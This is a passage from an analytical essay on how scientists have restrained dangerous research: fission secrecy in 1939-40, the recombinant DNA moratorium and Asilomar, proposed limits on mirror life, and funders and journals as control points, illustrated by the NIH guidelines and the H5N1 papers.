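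Other motives depended directly on personal networks. The French could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, especially one that, as far as they knew, came only from two Central European refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks they might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. Bohr had agreed to cooperate, but he drafted his letter to his own institute. Fermi had written to Paris, but about other things. Szilard's circle had prestigious supporters but did not use them in Paris, where they would have counted most. Even a letter from one of them might not have been enough, because it would not have answered Joliot's objections of principle or his worry about money.

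The French also overestimated how many rivals they had. The field was tiny, but like Fermi, they believed that physicists everywhere were hard at work on the question. The more rivals a team thinks it has, the less it can trust them all to keep a secret, so this belief gave the French little reason to wait. If Joliot's contacts had told him who was really doing the experiment, that might have helped as much as passing on a request for secrecy.

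At Columbia, Pegram decided after the French refusal that secrecy was hopeless. Szilard remembered a further reason for this decision. Rabi had visited the University of Illinois, found that a physicist there, Maurice Goldhaber, already knew Columbia's results, and took this as a sign that they had leaked. But Szilard had told Goldhaber himself, and Goldhaber had promised to keep quiet. This story rests on Szilard's memory of what Pegram told him, but it points to a general problem with secrets that friends share informally. Without a list of who is in on the secret, members cannot tell whether someone was told in confidence or learned it through a leak.

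Szilard also recalled Rabi warning him that he was the only one in the Columbia group who wanted secrecy, and that his position there would become difficult and eventually impossible. In the spring of 1939, the threat of losing standing made it harder to withhold results.

### What the French figure set off

The French estimate, published in *Nature* on 22 April 1939, convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and begin experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote separately to the War Office. Soviet physicists also wrote to their Academy of Sciences around this time, but Weart is less sure that the French work prompted them. He concludes that the secrecy plan came "within an inch of success" and then failed disastrously.

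A successful pact would probably have set the rival programmes back by months, not years. The discovery of fission was already public, and *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, 1986) describes how people almost immediately recognised it as a likely way of harnessing atomic energy. By February 1940 Szilard, the French team, Werner Heisenberg in Germany and several Soviet groups had all concluded, without publishing, that a reactor would run if somebody found a suitable moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Their work came after the French publication, so it cannot show how long they would have needed without that paper. But the field had two capable groups in March 1939, and within a year groups in at least four countries were doing closely related work.

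### Closing the gaps in 1940

Before the war, the Paris and Columbia teams used and quoted each other's results, which Kowarski calls "collaboration by publication" in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World War II*. The outbreak of war in September 1939 ended open exchange in much of Europe. Scientists in France, Britain and Germany withheld their fission work, while physicists in the United States and other neutral countries went on publishing almost as before.

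Szilard began with the papers he could influence. In February 1940 he finished a long calculation showing that a reactor would probably work, and asked the *Physical Review* not to print it until further notice. In April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. He understood that withholding work hurts a young scientist's career more than a famous one's. He therefore suggested to Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the government's new uranium committee, a special fund to supplement the salaries of physicists who had not yet made their names. Olson would have called this a selective incentive. Briggs's committee did not take up the idea. At its meeting in late April, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they thought necessary.

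That spring Anderson and Fermi measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs very few, so it would serve as a moderator. When Szilard suggested withholding the figure, Fermi lost his temper. But Pegram, who had given up on secrecy a year earlier, asked Fermi to keep the result quiet, and he did. German scientists later concluded from their own faulty experiments that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Withholding it also misled the British, who followed the French team in preferring deuterium and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

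In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper he had written for the *Physical Review*. He argued that neutrons in a reactor would turn ordinary uranium, in several steps, into a new element that could itself undergo fission. That element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard wrote back that his own paper was secret, implying that there was an official effort to withhold such work, and persuaded Turner to ask for a delay. Personal contacts gave early warning in this case because Turner had doubts and knew whom to ask.

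Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, at Berkeley, had no such doubts. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed their letter reporting that uranium bombarded with neutrons produces neptunium, the first step in Turner's sequence. Ernest Lawrence, also at Berkeley, had probably heard about the 1939 plan, and Tate had been part of it, but neither stopped the letter. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. McMillan and Abelson were studying elements heavier than uranium and had not seen the connection with fission, so they published because they were unaware of the risk, not because they defected or judged it too optimistically.

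The results that physicists published and withheld, most of which Weart lists, suggest when silence was worth something.

| Result | Who had it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Fission releases neutrons, and more than one on average | Paris, Columbia | Paris published in March and April 1939, Columbia in April |
| A reactor will run with a suitable moderator | Szilard, Paris, Heisenberg, Soviet groups | None of them published, but Germany had it anyway |
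| Carbon is a suitable moderator | Columbia | Withheld, while German scientists got the wrong answer |
| Uranium can be turned into neptunium | Berkeley | Published in June 1940 |
| A reactor will make plutonium, which can undergo fission | Turner | Withheld |

Silence about reactors in general kept little from Germany, because German physicists had worked out the same ideas. Withholding the carbon measurement mattered only because the Germans then made a mistake that the correct figure would have exposed. Turner's idea may not have stayed secret for long, since Cockcroft was suggesting research on plutonium by December 1940, according to the Smyth Report.

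### Breit's committee

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had known Szilard and Eugene Wigner, another member of the 1939 group, for years. Long conversations with them had alerted him to the problem. Unlike Szilard, he belonged to the official bodies of American science. The American Institute of Physics lists him as a member of the National Research Council's Division of Physical Sciences from 1938 and of the National Academy of Sciences from 1939. At a meeting of the division, he argued that somebody should control publication on fission. The division set up a committee on publications and put Breit in charge of its subcommittee on uranium.

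*Gregory Breit* (Weart, 1975), a telephone interview, records Breit's memories of the meeting. Some of those present were sceptical, including Lee DuBridge, who later told Breit that he had been wrong. Breit described his subcommittee as dealing with isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium. He consulted people he trusted who had no official clearance, which some people found questionable. He left out Szilard, who had done most to bring about the review of papers, because some people were prejudiced against him.

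When an editor doubted whether a paper on fission was safe to print, he sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through the main committee's chairman. Breit usually circulated it to the five other members of the subcommittee, then told the editor what they had decided. The reviewers passed harmless papers and held back sensitive ones, which a limited number of researchers could still read. Breit said he expected to publish these eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Editors agreed, and Weart writes that within a few weeks Breit had imposed total censorship on American fission research.

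The *Physical Review* honored its agreement after the war. Robert Garisto, an editor at the American Physical Society, which publishes the journal, found Tate's letters from 1946 and described them in APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). Tate had a list of 18 withheld papers on nuclear physics. Two of them, received in January and March 1941, reported the discovery of plutonium, and McMillan was an author of the earlier one. Tate asked the society's president, Edward Condon, whether publication would be wise, and then consulted Richard Tolman, who had led the wartime project's committee on declassification. Tolman replied that neither the author nor the editor had any legal duty to consult anyone, but that a prudent editor would seek advice. The plutonium papers appeared in the April 1946 issue. McMillan and his co-author Glenn Seaborg still received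 credit for the work despite the five-year delay, and shared a Nobel Prize for it in 1951.

### What had changed since Joliot's refusal

The war in Europe was the most obvious change, but American physicists had kept publishing through its first nine months. Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed his proposal six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". Weart dates the proposal to around the beginning of June, when France was close to defeat. The Smyth Report dates it to April, before Germany attacked France. If the April date is right, the French collapse did not prompt Breit's proposal, although it may have helped to persuade the editors.

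The war also reduced the number of people who had to agree to secrecy. In 1939 a refusal from Paris was enough to ruin the plan, because one group could publish what the others withheld. By the middle of 1940 British, French and German scientists were already withholding their work for their own reasons, so American physicists could protect their results without first persuading anyone abroad. This made an agreement within one country far more useful than it would have been a year before, and it may have mattered as much as the change in mood.

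Breit's committee had no legal power, and the Smyth Report calls the whole arrangement purely voluntary, but official standing gave his letters an authority that the telegram to Halban had lacked. Turner's case is slight evidence that official standing mattered. Szilard's reply to him only hinted at an official effort, and Turner agreed to wait. But Turner was already uneasy about his paper and might have agreed without the hint.

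The review committee made the most difference to cases like McMillan and Abelson's. An editor can refer a paper to the committee even if its authors don't suspect that it is dangerous, whereas a promise among friends works only if they recognize which results to withhold. Weart notes that nearly all the important physics papers in the United States passed through Tate's office, so the plan relied on a few editors instead of every laboratory. When physicists disagreed about a paper, six people decided, much as Bostrom and colleagues recommend when any one of several well-meaning groups could act alone.

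The order of events suggests that physicists came to accept secrecy before there was a formal system to enforce it. By mid-May Columbia had its carbon result, and Pegram asked Fermi to keep it secret without any committee telling him to. Turner held back his work before Breit's plan was running. Voluntary restraint was therefore enough to protect two important secrets, but it did not stop the neptunium letter from being published.

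The committee's later record is harder to judge. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects at universities and other institutions, and secrecy held even though many more groups were doing the work than in 1939. But those groups worked under government contracts, and the Smyth Report explains that war work soon absorbed most physicists and left the committee with almost no papers to review. TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because there was so little new research that was not secret.

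### How much the network achieved

Katja Grace, whose study of Asilomar found that informal ties helped to produce the recombinant DNA pause, also wrote a report on Szilard. MIRI's *New report* summarises her conclusions but cautions that nobody has vetted them separately. She judges that Szilard kept many sensitive results from being published and seems to have encouraged others to keep secrets, but that the effort largely ended when Joliot declined to cooperate. She thinks Szilard probably slowed the German project in expectation. This may have made little difference, because the German programme fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons.

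Her estimate of the effect on Germany seems sound, and more cautious than Weart's speculation about carbon. The claim that the effort largely ended with Joliot fits the 1939 plan but not what followed. The carbon figure and Turner's paper, probably the two most valuable secrets, both date from 1940, and Szilard asked for both to be withheld. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian says that Szilard's campaign for self-censorship was his most important contribution, more so than his patent or the letter he drafted for Einstein to send to President Roosevelt. Wellerstein argues that the campaign made physicists think concretely about secrecy and led to the first serious system for reviewing their papers on security grounds.

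Without personal ties Szilard could hardly have won support in Britain, Washington and Copenhagen so quickly, or reached Joliot's team at all. Those ties also brought Turner's paper to him in time and drew Breit into the campaign. But they could not make physicists agree about the danger, and in 1939 the network upheld the norm of open publication. Colleagues pressed Szilard to give way on secrecy that spring, and in June 1940 they protested against the publication of McMillan and Abelson's letter. This social pressure favoured secrecy only after most physicists had come to believe in it.

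Physicists also lost control of the arrangement once it worked. Wellerstein describes how individual self-censorship became review by journals, then secrecy under civilian government bodies, and finally, by 1943, military secrecy. The people who started the secrecy expected it to be temporary, and even the military planners thought most of it would end shortly after the war.

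## Acting early, while a field is small: recombinant DNA and mirror life

American physicists could agree on fission secrecy in 1940 partly because the war had already silenced most of the groups abroad. Researchers usually can't count on an outside event like that, and the number of groups they need to persuade may grow while they wait for agreement about a danger.

### How fast a field grows

Derek de Solla Price, who wrote about invisible colleges, also measured the growth of science in *Little Science, Big Science*. By his count, the numbers of journals, papers and scientists had been growing exponentially for two or three centuries, doubling every ten to fifteen years. With a doubling time of 15 years, the number of scientists doubles three times during a 45-year career, so seven of every eight scientists in history would have started work in the previous 45 years.

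Price knew that science could not keep growing exponentially, because it would run out of people and money. He expected its growth to follow an S-shaped logistic curve, which looks exponential at first, climbs fastest halfway to its ceiling, and then flattens.

A new field can grow much faster than science as a whole. Suppose five groups can do a dangerous experiment today and their number doubles every year. Each group has a 1% chance of defecting in any year, and the defection formula gives the chance that none of them defects. The last two columns of the table describe the same field if it levels off at 200 groups.

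| Years from now | Groups, if they keep doubling | Chance that all hold that year | Groups, with a ceiling of 200 | Chance that all hold that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 95% | 5 | 95% |
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 10 | 90% |
| 2 | 20 | 82% | 19 | 83% |
| 3 | 40 | 67% | 34 | 71% |
| 4 | 80 | 45% | 58 | 56% |
| 5 | 160 | 20% | 90 | 40% |

For the first two years, the two fields are almost identical, so their members could not tell from past growth whether a ceiling was near.

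The table treats each year separately. In the field that keeps doubling, a moratorium covering all six years would have only a 4% chance of holding, and about half the risk would come from the last year. A pause in the first year alone would have a 95% chance of holding, but it would not by itself restrain the 160 groups that exist five years later. Acting early therefore has a lasting effect only if newcomers inherit the rules, or if the pause slows the arrival of new groups.

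Real capable groups do not multiply this smoothly, since one easier method can create many of them within months.

### Collingridge's dilemma

A field's growth is a reason to act early, but researchers know least about the danger at the start. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms well enough to know what to change. By the time the harms are obvious, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

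Every new group in a field adds people whose grants and careers depend on the work. But waiting also has an advantage, because better evidence may make each group less likely to defect. In the example above, the number of groups rises 32-fold in five years, so waiting helps only if the evidence cuts each group's chance of defecting to less than about 1/32 of what it was. Suppose the danger looks so speculative at first that each of the five groups has a 5% chance of defecting. There is then a 77% chance that all five hold back. If five years of evidence reduce each group's chance of defecting to 0.1%, there is an 85% chance that all 160 groups hold back, so waiting was better. If the evidence only reduces it to 1%, there is a 20% chance that they all hold back.

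Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they could easily reverse if they turned out to be wrong, rather than count on better forecasting to solve the problem. A moratorium of a few months fits that advice well, since it only delays the work. Refusing to create an organism that nobody could recall also fits it.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

The restraint in molecular biology began with the experiment that Robert Pollack questioned. By 1972 Berg's group had joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer, to DNA from the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Pollack worried that the hybrid might get into living *E. coli* and endanger laboratory workers. Grace describes putting the DNA into bacteria as Berg's natural next step. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg had not planned to do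 so deliberately, but held off because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe.

In the summer of 1973, scientists at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids heard Herbert Boyer describe a much easier way to combine DNA from any two organisms. They voted to raise their concerns with the National Academy of Sciences, and the conference's co-chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to its president and made the letter public. They asked for a group to examine the risks but did not ask anyone to stop work. The academy's president turned to Paul Berg, who met seven colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. The letter they wrote, now known as the Berg letter, appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974.

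Its signatories asked scientists to halt experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. They also asked for a halt to experiments joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. For putting any other animal DNA into bacteria, they asked colleagues only to think carefully first. Many scientists protested, and James Watson, a discoverer of DNA's structure who had signed the letter, soon changed his mind. The National Library of Medicine nevertheless describes the moratorium as universally observed, and as the first voluntary one in the history of science.

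The moratorium lasted about seven months. The scientists who gathered at Asilomar in February 1975 had to decide whether to lift it and on what conditions. Lawyers and 16 journalists also attended. Berg and the other organisers expected no consensus and had planned to issue the recommendations as their own statement, without a vote. On the last day the participants insisted on voting and overwhelmingly supported the recommendations. Watson, Stanley Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against. The organisers then edited the statement further, which displeased some who had voted for it.

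| Step | Who decided | What researchers held back |
|---|---|---|
| Berg's experiment, by 1972 | Berg, after talking to colleagues | Further work with the SV40 hybrid |
| Gordon conference, summer 1973 | A vote of those present | Nothing |
| Berg letter, July 1974 | A committee of the National Academy of Sciences | Two kinds of experiment, until a conference could meet |
| Asilomar, February 1975 | The organisers, with a vote of the participants | A small class of the most dangerous experiments; the rest resumed under four levels of precaution |

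None of these people could order a laboratory to do anything. The academy and the signatories gave the Berg letter prestige, but their authority depended on other scientists' respect for them. No institution that could withhold funding backed the rules until 1976, when the National Institutes of Health issued its guidelines.

### Signs that the window was closing

David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, told Grace that he knew of nobody who had predicted Boyer's method. After 1973 almost any competent laboratory could make new combinations of genes, possibly in large quantities. In the year between Boyer's talk and the Berg letter, nobody asked the growing number of capable groups to hold anything back.

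The newcomers also knew less about handling microbes. Berg noticed that more and more of the people working with viruses were biochemists, who thought of viruses as chemical reagents and had never learned a microbiologist's precautions. Their habits shocked more experienced colleagues. Grace found that leading scientists became much more concerned about recombinant DNA once less skilled researchers could use it. The leading scientists may have been right that beginners were more dangerous, or may have been judging other people's experiments more harshly than their own. Pollack believed he would probably have explained his worries away if his own work had been at stake.

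Companies were already interested, and a few took part in the discussions as early as Asilomar. Berg later advised publicly funded scientists who are worried about their research to find common cause with the public before companies get involved.

This suggests that a moratorium would have been harder to arrange in 1978 than in 1974, but it doesn't prove that the 1974 one worked because the field was small. Nobody counted the capable groups at the time. Even if there had been fifty, each with a 1% chance per year of breaking the moratorium, the chance that all of them complied for the full seven months would have been about 75%. The moratorium would therefore probably have held in either a small or a fairly large field, perhaps simply because it was short. Nobody checked on laboratories either, so a violation could have gone unnoticed.

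The Asilomar scientists acted while their field was small, but the experiments that worried them were already possible. Baltimore recalled that they spent little time on dangers more than five years away because they were busy with the present ones. The immediacy of the danger probably made it easier to persuade people. It also means that Asilomar shows only that a field can act on an immediate risk, not that one can act decades ahead.

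### Critics, and a danger that proved small

Most criticism of Asilomar concerned who took part. The organisers chose participants mainly for their knowledge of the field, so most participants stood to gain if the research continued. Critics complained that specialists in health and the environment had little say. The historian Sheldon Krimsky objected that participants considered the hazards of experiments they wanted to do but ignored commercial and other uses. The organisers had deliberately left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. They also declined to publish at length the views of a working group that disagreed with the recommendations. Krimsky suspected they feared that visible disagreement would invite outsiders to take control.

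These complaints are partly about the field's small size. A small field can agree quickly because its members share a profession and an interest in continuing the work, but for the same reason its agreement may be too lenient. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the local council stepped in, banning the research for a time and then setting up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists.

Within a few years, experience showed that the hazards were minimal. DNA turned out to move between species in nature more often than anyone had known in 1975, and engineered bacteria had no special ability to spread. Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known this. Grace found no strong evidence that disaster had been close, and no strong argument for safety that people at the time should have noticed. The moratorium's supporters had claimed only that they could not rule out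 disaster, not that it was likely.

The false alarm delayed a few kinds of experiment by about seven months. Berg believes that scientists won public trust because they raised the alarm themselves. But fear of engineered organisms may have drawn attention away from natural ones, which Baltimore considers more promising as weapons.

A harmless outcome also leaves the precautions untested. Part of the safety plan was to use weakened bacteria that were not supposed to survive outside a laboratory, but these proved hardier than their makers had believed. Grace imagines dangerous organisms escaping about once a month and safety rules that halve the rate. If each escape causes a brief stomach ache, the rules halve the harm. If a single escape would destroy civilisation, they delay the disaster by only about a month. Researchers facing that kind of danger would have had to give up the experiments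 altogether, and Grace is not sure that the participants at Asilomar would have done so on a suspicion of moderate risk.

### Mirror life: stopping before anyone can start

Some biologists now face that harder question. Many of the molecules of life can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and living things use almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror organism would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems, predators and most antibiotics work by recognising the shapes of ordinary molecules, so a mirror bacterium might escape them and infect people, animals and plants. Sebastian Oehm, who helped write a long report on the subject, said in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* that there would be "no real way to get rid of it".

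Ireland (2026) notes in *Danger in the mirror* that scientists raised the possible danger of mirror organisms before the later alarm, warning in *Science* in 1992 that anyone making them should consider the consequences first. Funders in America, China and Europe still supported work toward making them, and in 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a team that hoped to build mirror cells.

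In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) lists nine countries where they worked, including China, India and the United States. They argued that nobody should create mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerges that the danger is not extraordinary. Some of them were giving up their own hopes of creating mirror life. In The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala says she had been working towards a mirror cell but stopped the year before, once she understood the risks.

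These scientists are acting much earlier than Berg did. They estimated in 2024 that the ability to make mirror life was at least a decade away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND in November, gives a range of ten to 30 years. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that no research group is known to be trying. No group can therefore make mirror life today, and for now scientists give up almost nothing by holding back. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this a rare and promising opportunity to prevent a global threat.

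But an agreement made while nobody can do the work has to hold later, when some people can. The recombinant DNA moratorium bound perhaps a few dozen groups for seven months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty groups become able to make mirror life and must refrain for thirty years. For a 95% chance that they all refrain, each group's chance of defecting in any year can be no more than about one in 12,000. *Mirror Life*, a March 2026 brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, warns that continued progress could make the work cheaper and simpler and so widen the range of people who might try it. Any promise by today's 38 signatories covers only a few of those people.

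Scientists who give up mirror life lose much less than scientists in Berg's time would have lost by stopping recombinant DNA research for good. Recombinant DNA offered answers to an enormous number of scientific questions, whereas WHO sees few foreseeable benefits in mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity and ambition. Individual mirror molecules can make longer-lasting medicines, but chemists should be able to produce enough of them without a living organism. Well-meaning researchers should therefore be less likely to defect, though this does nothing to deter someone who wants a weapon.

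### Arguments about the danger and the line

Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, asked several experts about the threat, and one did not take it seriously at all because nobody has come close to making mirror life. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, thinks much of the discussion is speculative because nobody knows whether such an organism would be viable or stable outside tightly controlled conditions. The remoteness of mirror life is a good reason not to panic, but it is a weak objection to restraint, because supporters of restraint want to act now because mirror life is still remote.

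Robinson's point about speculation is stronger, and is Collingridge's dilemma in an extreme form. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, an article by academics at the National University of Singapore, concedes that some of the feared effects cannot be confirmed without making the organism. Waiting for conclusive evidence would therefore mean waiting until someone had made it. Some evidence is available sooner, however. The biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady told Ireland that the next step should be to check whether immune systems would miss mirror bacteria, using experiments that do not bring anyone closer to making them. Computer simulations from his organisation, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against the bacteria, but the evidence on immunity is less certain. If the experiments showed that ordinary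 immune systems cope well, the case for a ban would weaken considerably.

It is also uncertain how long researchers have to settle this. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that a sufficiently powerful AI model, more capable than any that existed then, could considerably shorten the time needed to create mirror life. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe finds that many people in science and government feel it is too early for rules. She asks what signs would show that it was no longer too early, and who would be responsible for watching for them. These are useful questions for any young field, because naming the signs in advance makes it harder to keep postponing the decision each year.

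The sharpest dispute is over where research should stop. Almost nobody defends making a mirror organism, but much of the research that would make one easier to create also serves medicine. Biosecurity specialists tend to want research to stop well short of that point, while people in biomedicine and biotechnology fear losing valuable treatments. Fady proposes starting with a rule he considers uncontroversial, against research that aims directly at creating mirror life. That rule would be easy to agree on, but others could still make mirror life easier to create while doing research for good reasons, until the remaining step was small enough for many more groups to take.

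The Singapore academics prefer closer scrutiny at each stage to drawing a single line. Berg's committee did not have to draw one, because the experiments it wanted to stop were themselves dangerous.

### Official positions in late 2026

Scientists and officials have so far made more statements than rules:

- At a conference in 2025 to mark fifty years since Asilomar, participants signed an entreaty against creating mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks.
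- UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium.
- The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board wants a global forum to define red lines well before mirror life becomes feasible.
- Several American funders refuse to pay for research aimed at creating it, while Britain's main public funder, UKRI, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

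Scientists and policymakers met again in Singapore on 28 and 29 September 2026 to work on recommendations. There is still no binding global ban. As of mid-September, no government had banned the research by law either, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), which describes scientists as divided over whether a ban is right at this stage.

The strongest official measure is a United States policy, issued on 20 July 2026, that bars federal money for research that makes biological agents more dangerous (United States Government, 2026). A footnote places the creation of mirror organisms in that category. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose their grants and, for up to five years, their eligibility for federal life-science funds. Even some people who favour tighter control criticise the wider policy. According to the Chinese article, the Stanford epidemiologist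 Marc Lipsitch said its wording left so much uncertain that it could prove either too lax or too strict.

Institutions that take federal money for life sciences must also report dangerous work that others pay for. Those that take none are only strongly encouraged to supervise themselves, and warned that failing to do so may count against them if they ever apply for federal funding. According to another footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would take further legislation.

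## Journals, funders and conferences as points of control

Researchers who want federal money for life sciences must follow the American policy of July 2026, whether or not they agree that mirror bacteria are dangerous. When most of a field depends on one funder or a few journals, the people who run them can decide for thousands of researchers who might never have agreed among themselves.

The defection formula gives a rough estimate of how much this helps. Suppose a field has 50 capable groups, and 45 depend on a funder that refuses to pay for a dangerous experiment. Without the refusal, each of the 45 would have a 1% chance of going ahead in a given year. The other five have their own money and are less cautious, so each has a 10% chance. The chance that at least one group goes ahead is 62% without the refusal. If the refusal stops all 45, the chance falls to 41%, so stopping nine-tenths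 of the groups removes only about a third of the risk.

Three tests help to judge a point of control, or gate:

- **Coverage:** what share of the work has to pass through it?
- **Timing:** does the gatekeeper decide before the work is done?
- **Cost of refusal:** what does a group lose if the gatekeeper turns it away, and can it go elsewhere?

Funders can enforce a moratorium because scientists ask for money before they start. Journal editors see finished work, so they can only stop its publication. That was enough for Breit's wartime committee, which only wanted to keep American results from reaching Germany.

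### The NIH guidelines

Donald Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) during most of the controversy over recombinant DNA, notes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that the agency's grants reached even leading laboratories in Paris. The day after the Asilomar conference ended, a new NIH committee adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The full guidelines followed in June 1976 and still banned some experiments.

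Companies that took no NIH money were free to ignore the guidelines, but Grace found that groups not bound by them followed them voluntarily. Berg remembered that companies feared pickets. They also feared something stricter than the guidelines, because Congress was considering bills in 1977 that would have put industry under federal rules, and any open violation would have strengthened the case for them. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council made the guidelines binding on everyone, including companies.

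An incident at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) tested NIH's ability to enforce its rules. Early in 1977, researchers there were racing a Harvard group to copy the rat insulin gene in bacteria. They needed a cloning vector, a piece of DNA that carries a foreign gene into a cell, and the guidelines allowed only vectors that NIH had certified. The researchers used one called pBR322, which the agency's advisory committee had approved but its director had not yet certified. They later said they had misunderstood the procedure. They destroyed the bacteria, repeated the work with a certified vector, and announced their success in May. Most people outside the laboratory learned of the violation only in September, when the journalist Nicholas Wade reported it in *Science*. Two of the university's scientists had to explain it to a Senate subcommittee that November, but the laboratories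 kept their grants.

The researchers gave up a result in the middle of a race, so the rule clearly had some effect. But NIH had no inspectors who might have caught them, and it imposed no serious penalty. The violation was also mild, because NIH certified pBR322 that summer and it became one of the most widely used vectors in biology. The case is therefore weak evidence of how the agency would have treated someone who did a banned experiment.

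A more serious breach brought heavier penalties. In 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, used altered genes to try to treat two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, without the approval he needed at home. He lost several NIH grants and resigned as head of his department. He faced these penalties even though he treated the patients abroad, because his career was in California.

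NIH still makes compliance with the guidelines a condition of its awards (NIH, 2026). It has proposed a successor policy that would extend coverage from genetically altered material to laboratory research with any known or potential biohazard, and compliance with that policy would also be a condition of award (NIH, 2026).

### The H5N1 papers

Journal editors faced a harder problem in 2011. H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin and Tokyo altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the animals flu researchers most often use as stand-ins for humans.

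The US government had funded both projects, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, and Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before any security review of his paper. In its account of the uproar that followed, *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The conference had no procedure for stopping him, and his talk revealed that the experiment was possible.

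Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The editors of both journals consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government on research that people might misuse. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that neither journal publish the details needed to repeat the experiments. Its main reason, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, was that the benefits to science and public health did not justify the security risk. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* reports that there was no precedent for withholding the results of a publicly funded project after submission because of possible misuse.

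Fouchier thought redaction would do more harm than good. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* sets out his argument that countries with infected birds needed to know which mutations to look for to stamp out an outbreak quickly. He also thought terrorists had much easier options than modifying H5N1. The board did not want to withhold the details from people with a legitimate need for them. It expected authorised researchers to receive the full papers, but no system existed for deciding who qualified or for keeping the details from spreading further.

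The advice lasted about three months. In February 2012 the World Health Organization convened a meeting, mostly of flu specialists, that favoured publishing the papers in full. The authors revised their papers, and Fouchier explained that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died. In March the board reversed its position, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper but only by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government still made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he could send his revised paper to *Science*. Both papers came out by June.

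The two journals controlled the papers completely, and rejection would have hurt scientists who wanted credit in a leading journal. But this control came late. The viruses already existed, so redacting the papers did nothing to reduce the risk of a laboratory accident. The reviewers had a few weeks to settle a question that the funder could have asked years earlier, when it approved the grants.

During the dispute, in January 2012, the lead researchers on both papers and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on research that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They extended the pause, then ended it a year after it began, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. No institution compelled them to stop, and the number of signatories was small enough to fit Rees's account of how fields hold back. But they stopped only after two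 teams had done the most controversial experiments, and amid a public outcry. When they lifted the pause, they said that scientists who depended on American money should wait until the US government had settled its rules. The funder could therefore prolong the restraint after the scientists were ready to resume.

### Federal money as a brake, 2014–2026

The US government used its funding more directly in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu viruses at federal laboratories. It stopped new grants for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals, and asked researchers who already had grants to pause voluntarily. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the government replaced it with a special review of such projects. By 2019 it had agreed to fund work by both Fouchier and Kawaoka again.

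The government acted earlier than the journals, since it could refuse to pay for an experiment that nobody had yet done. A laboratory with no other sponsor could lose years of work. But the pause didn't apply to research funded by foreign governments or private sponsors. The pause shows that withholding money can delay a line of work, but not that it can end one permanently.

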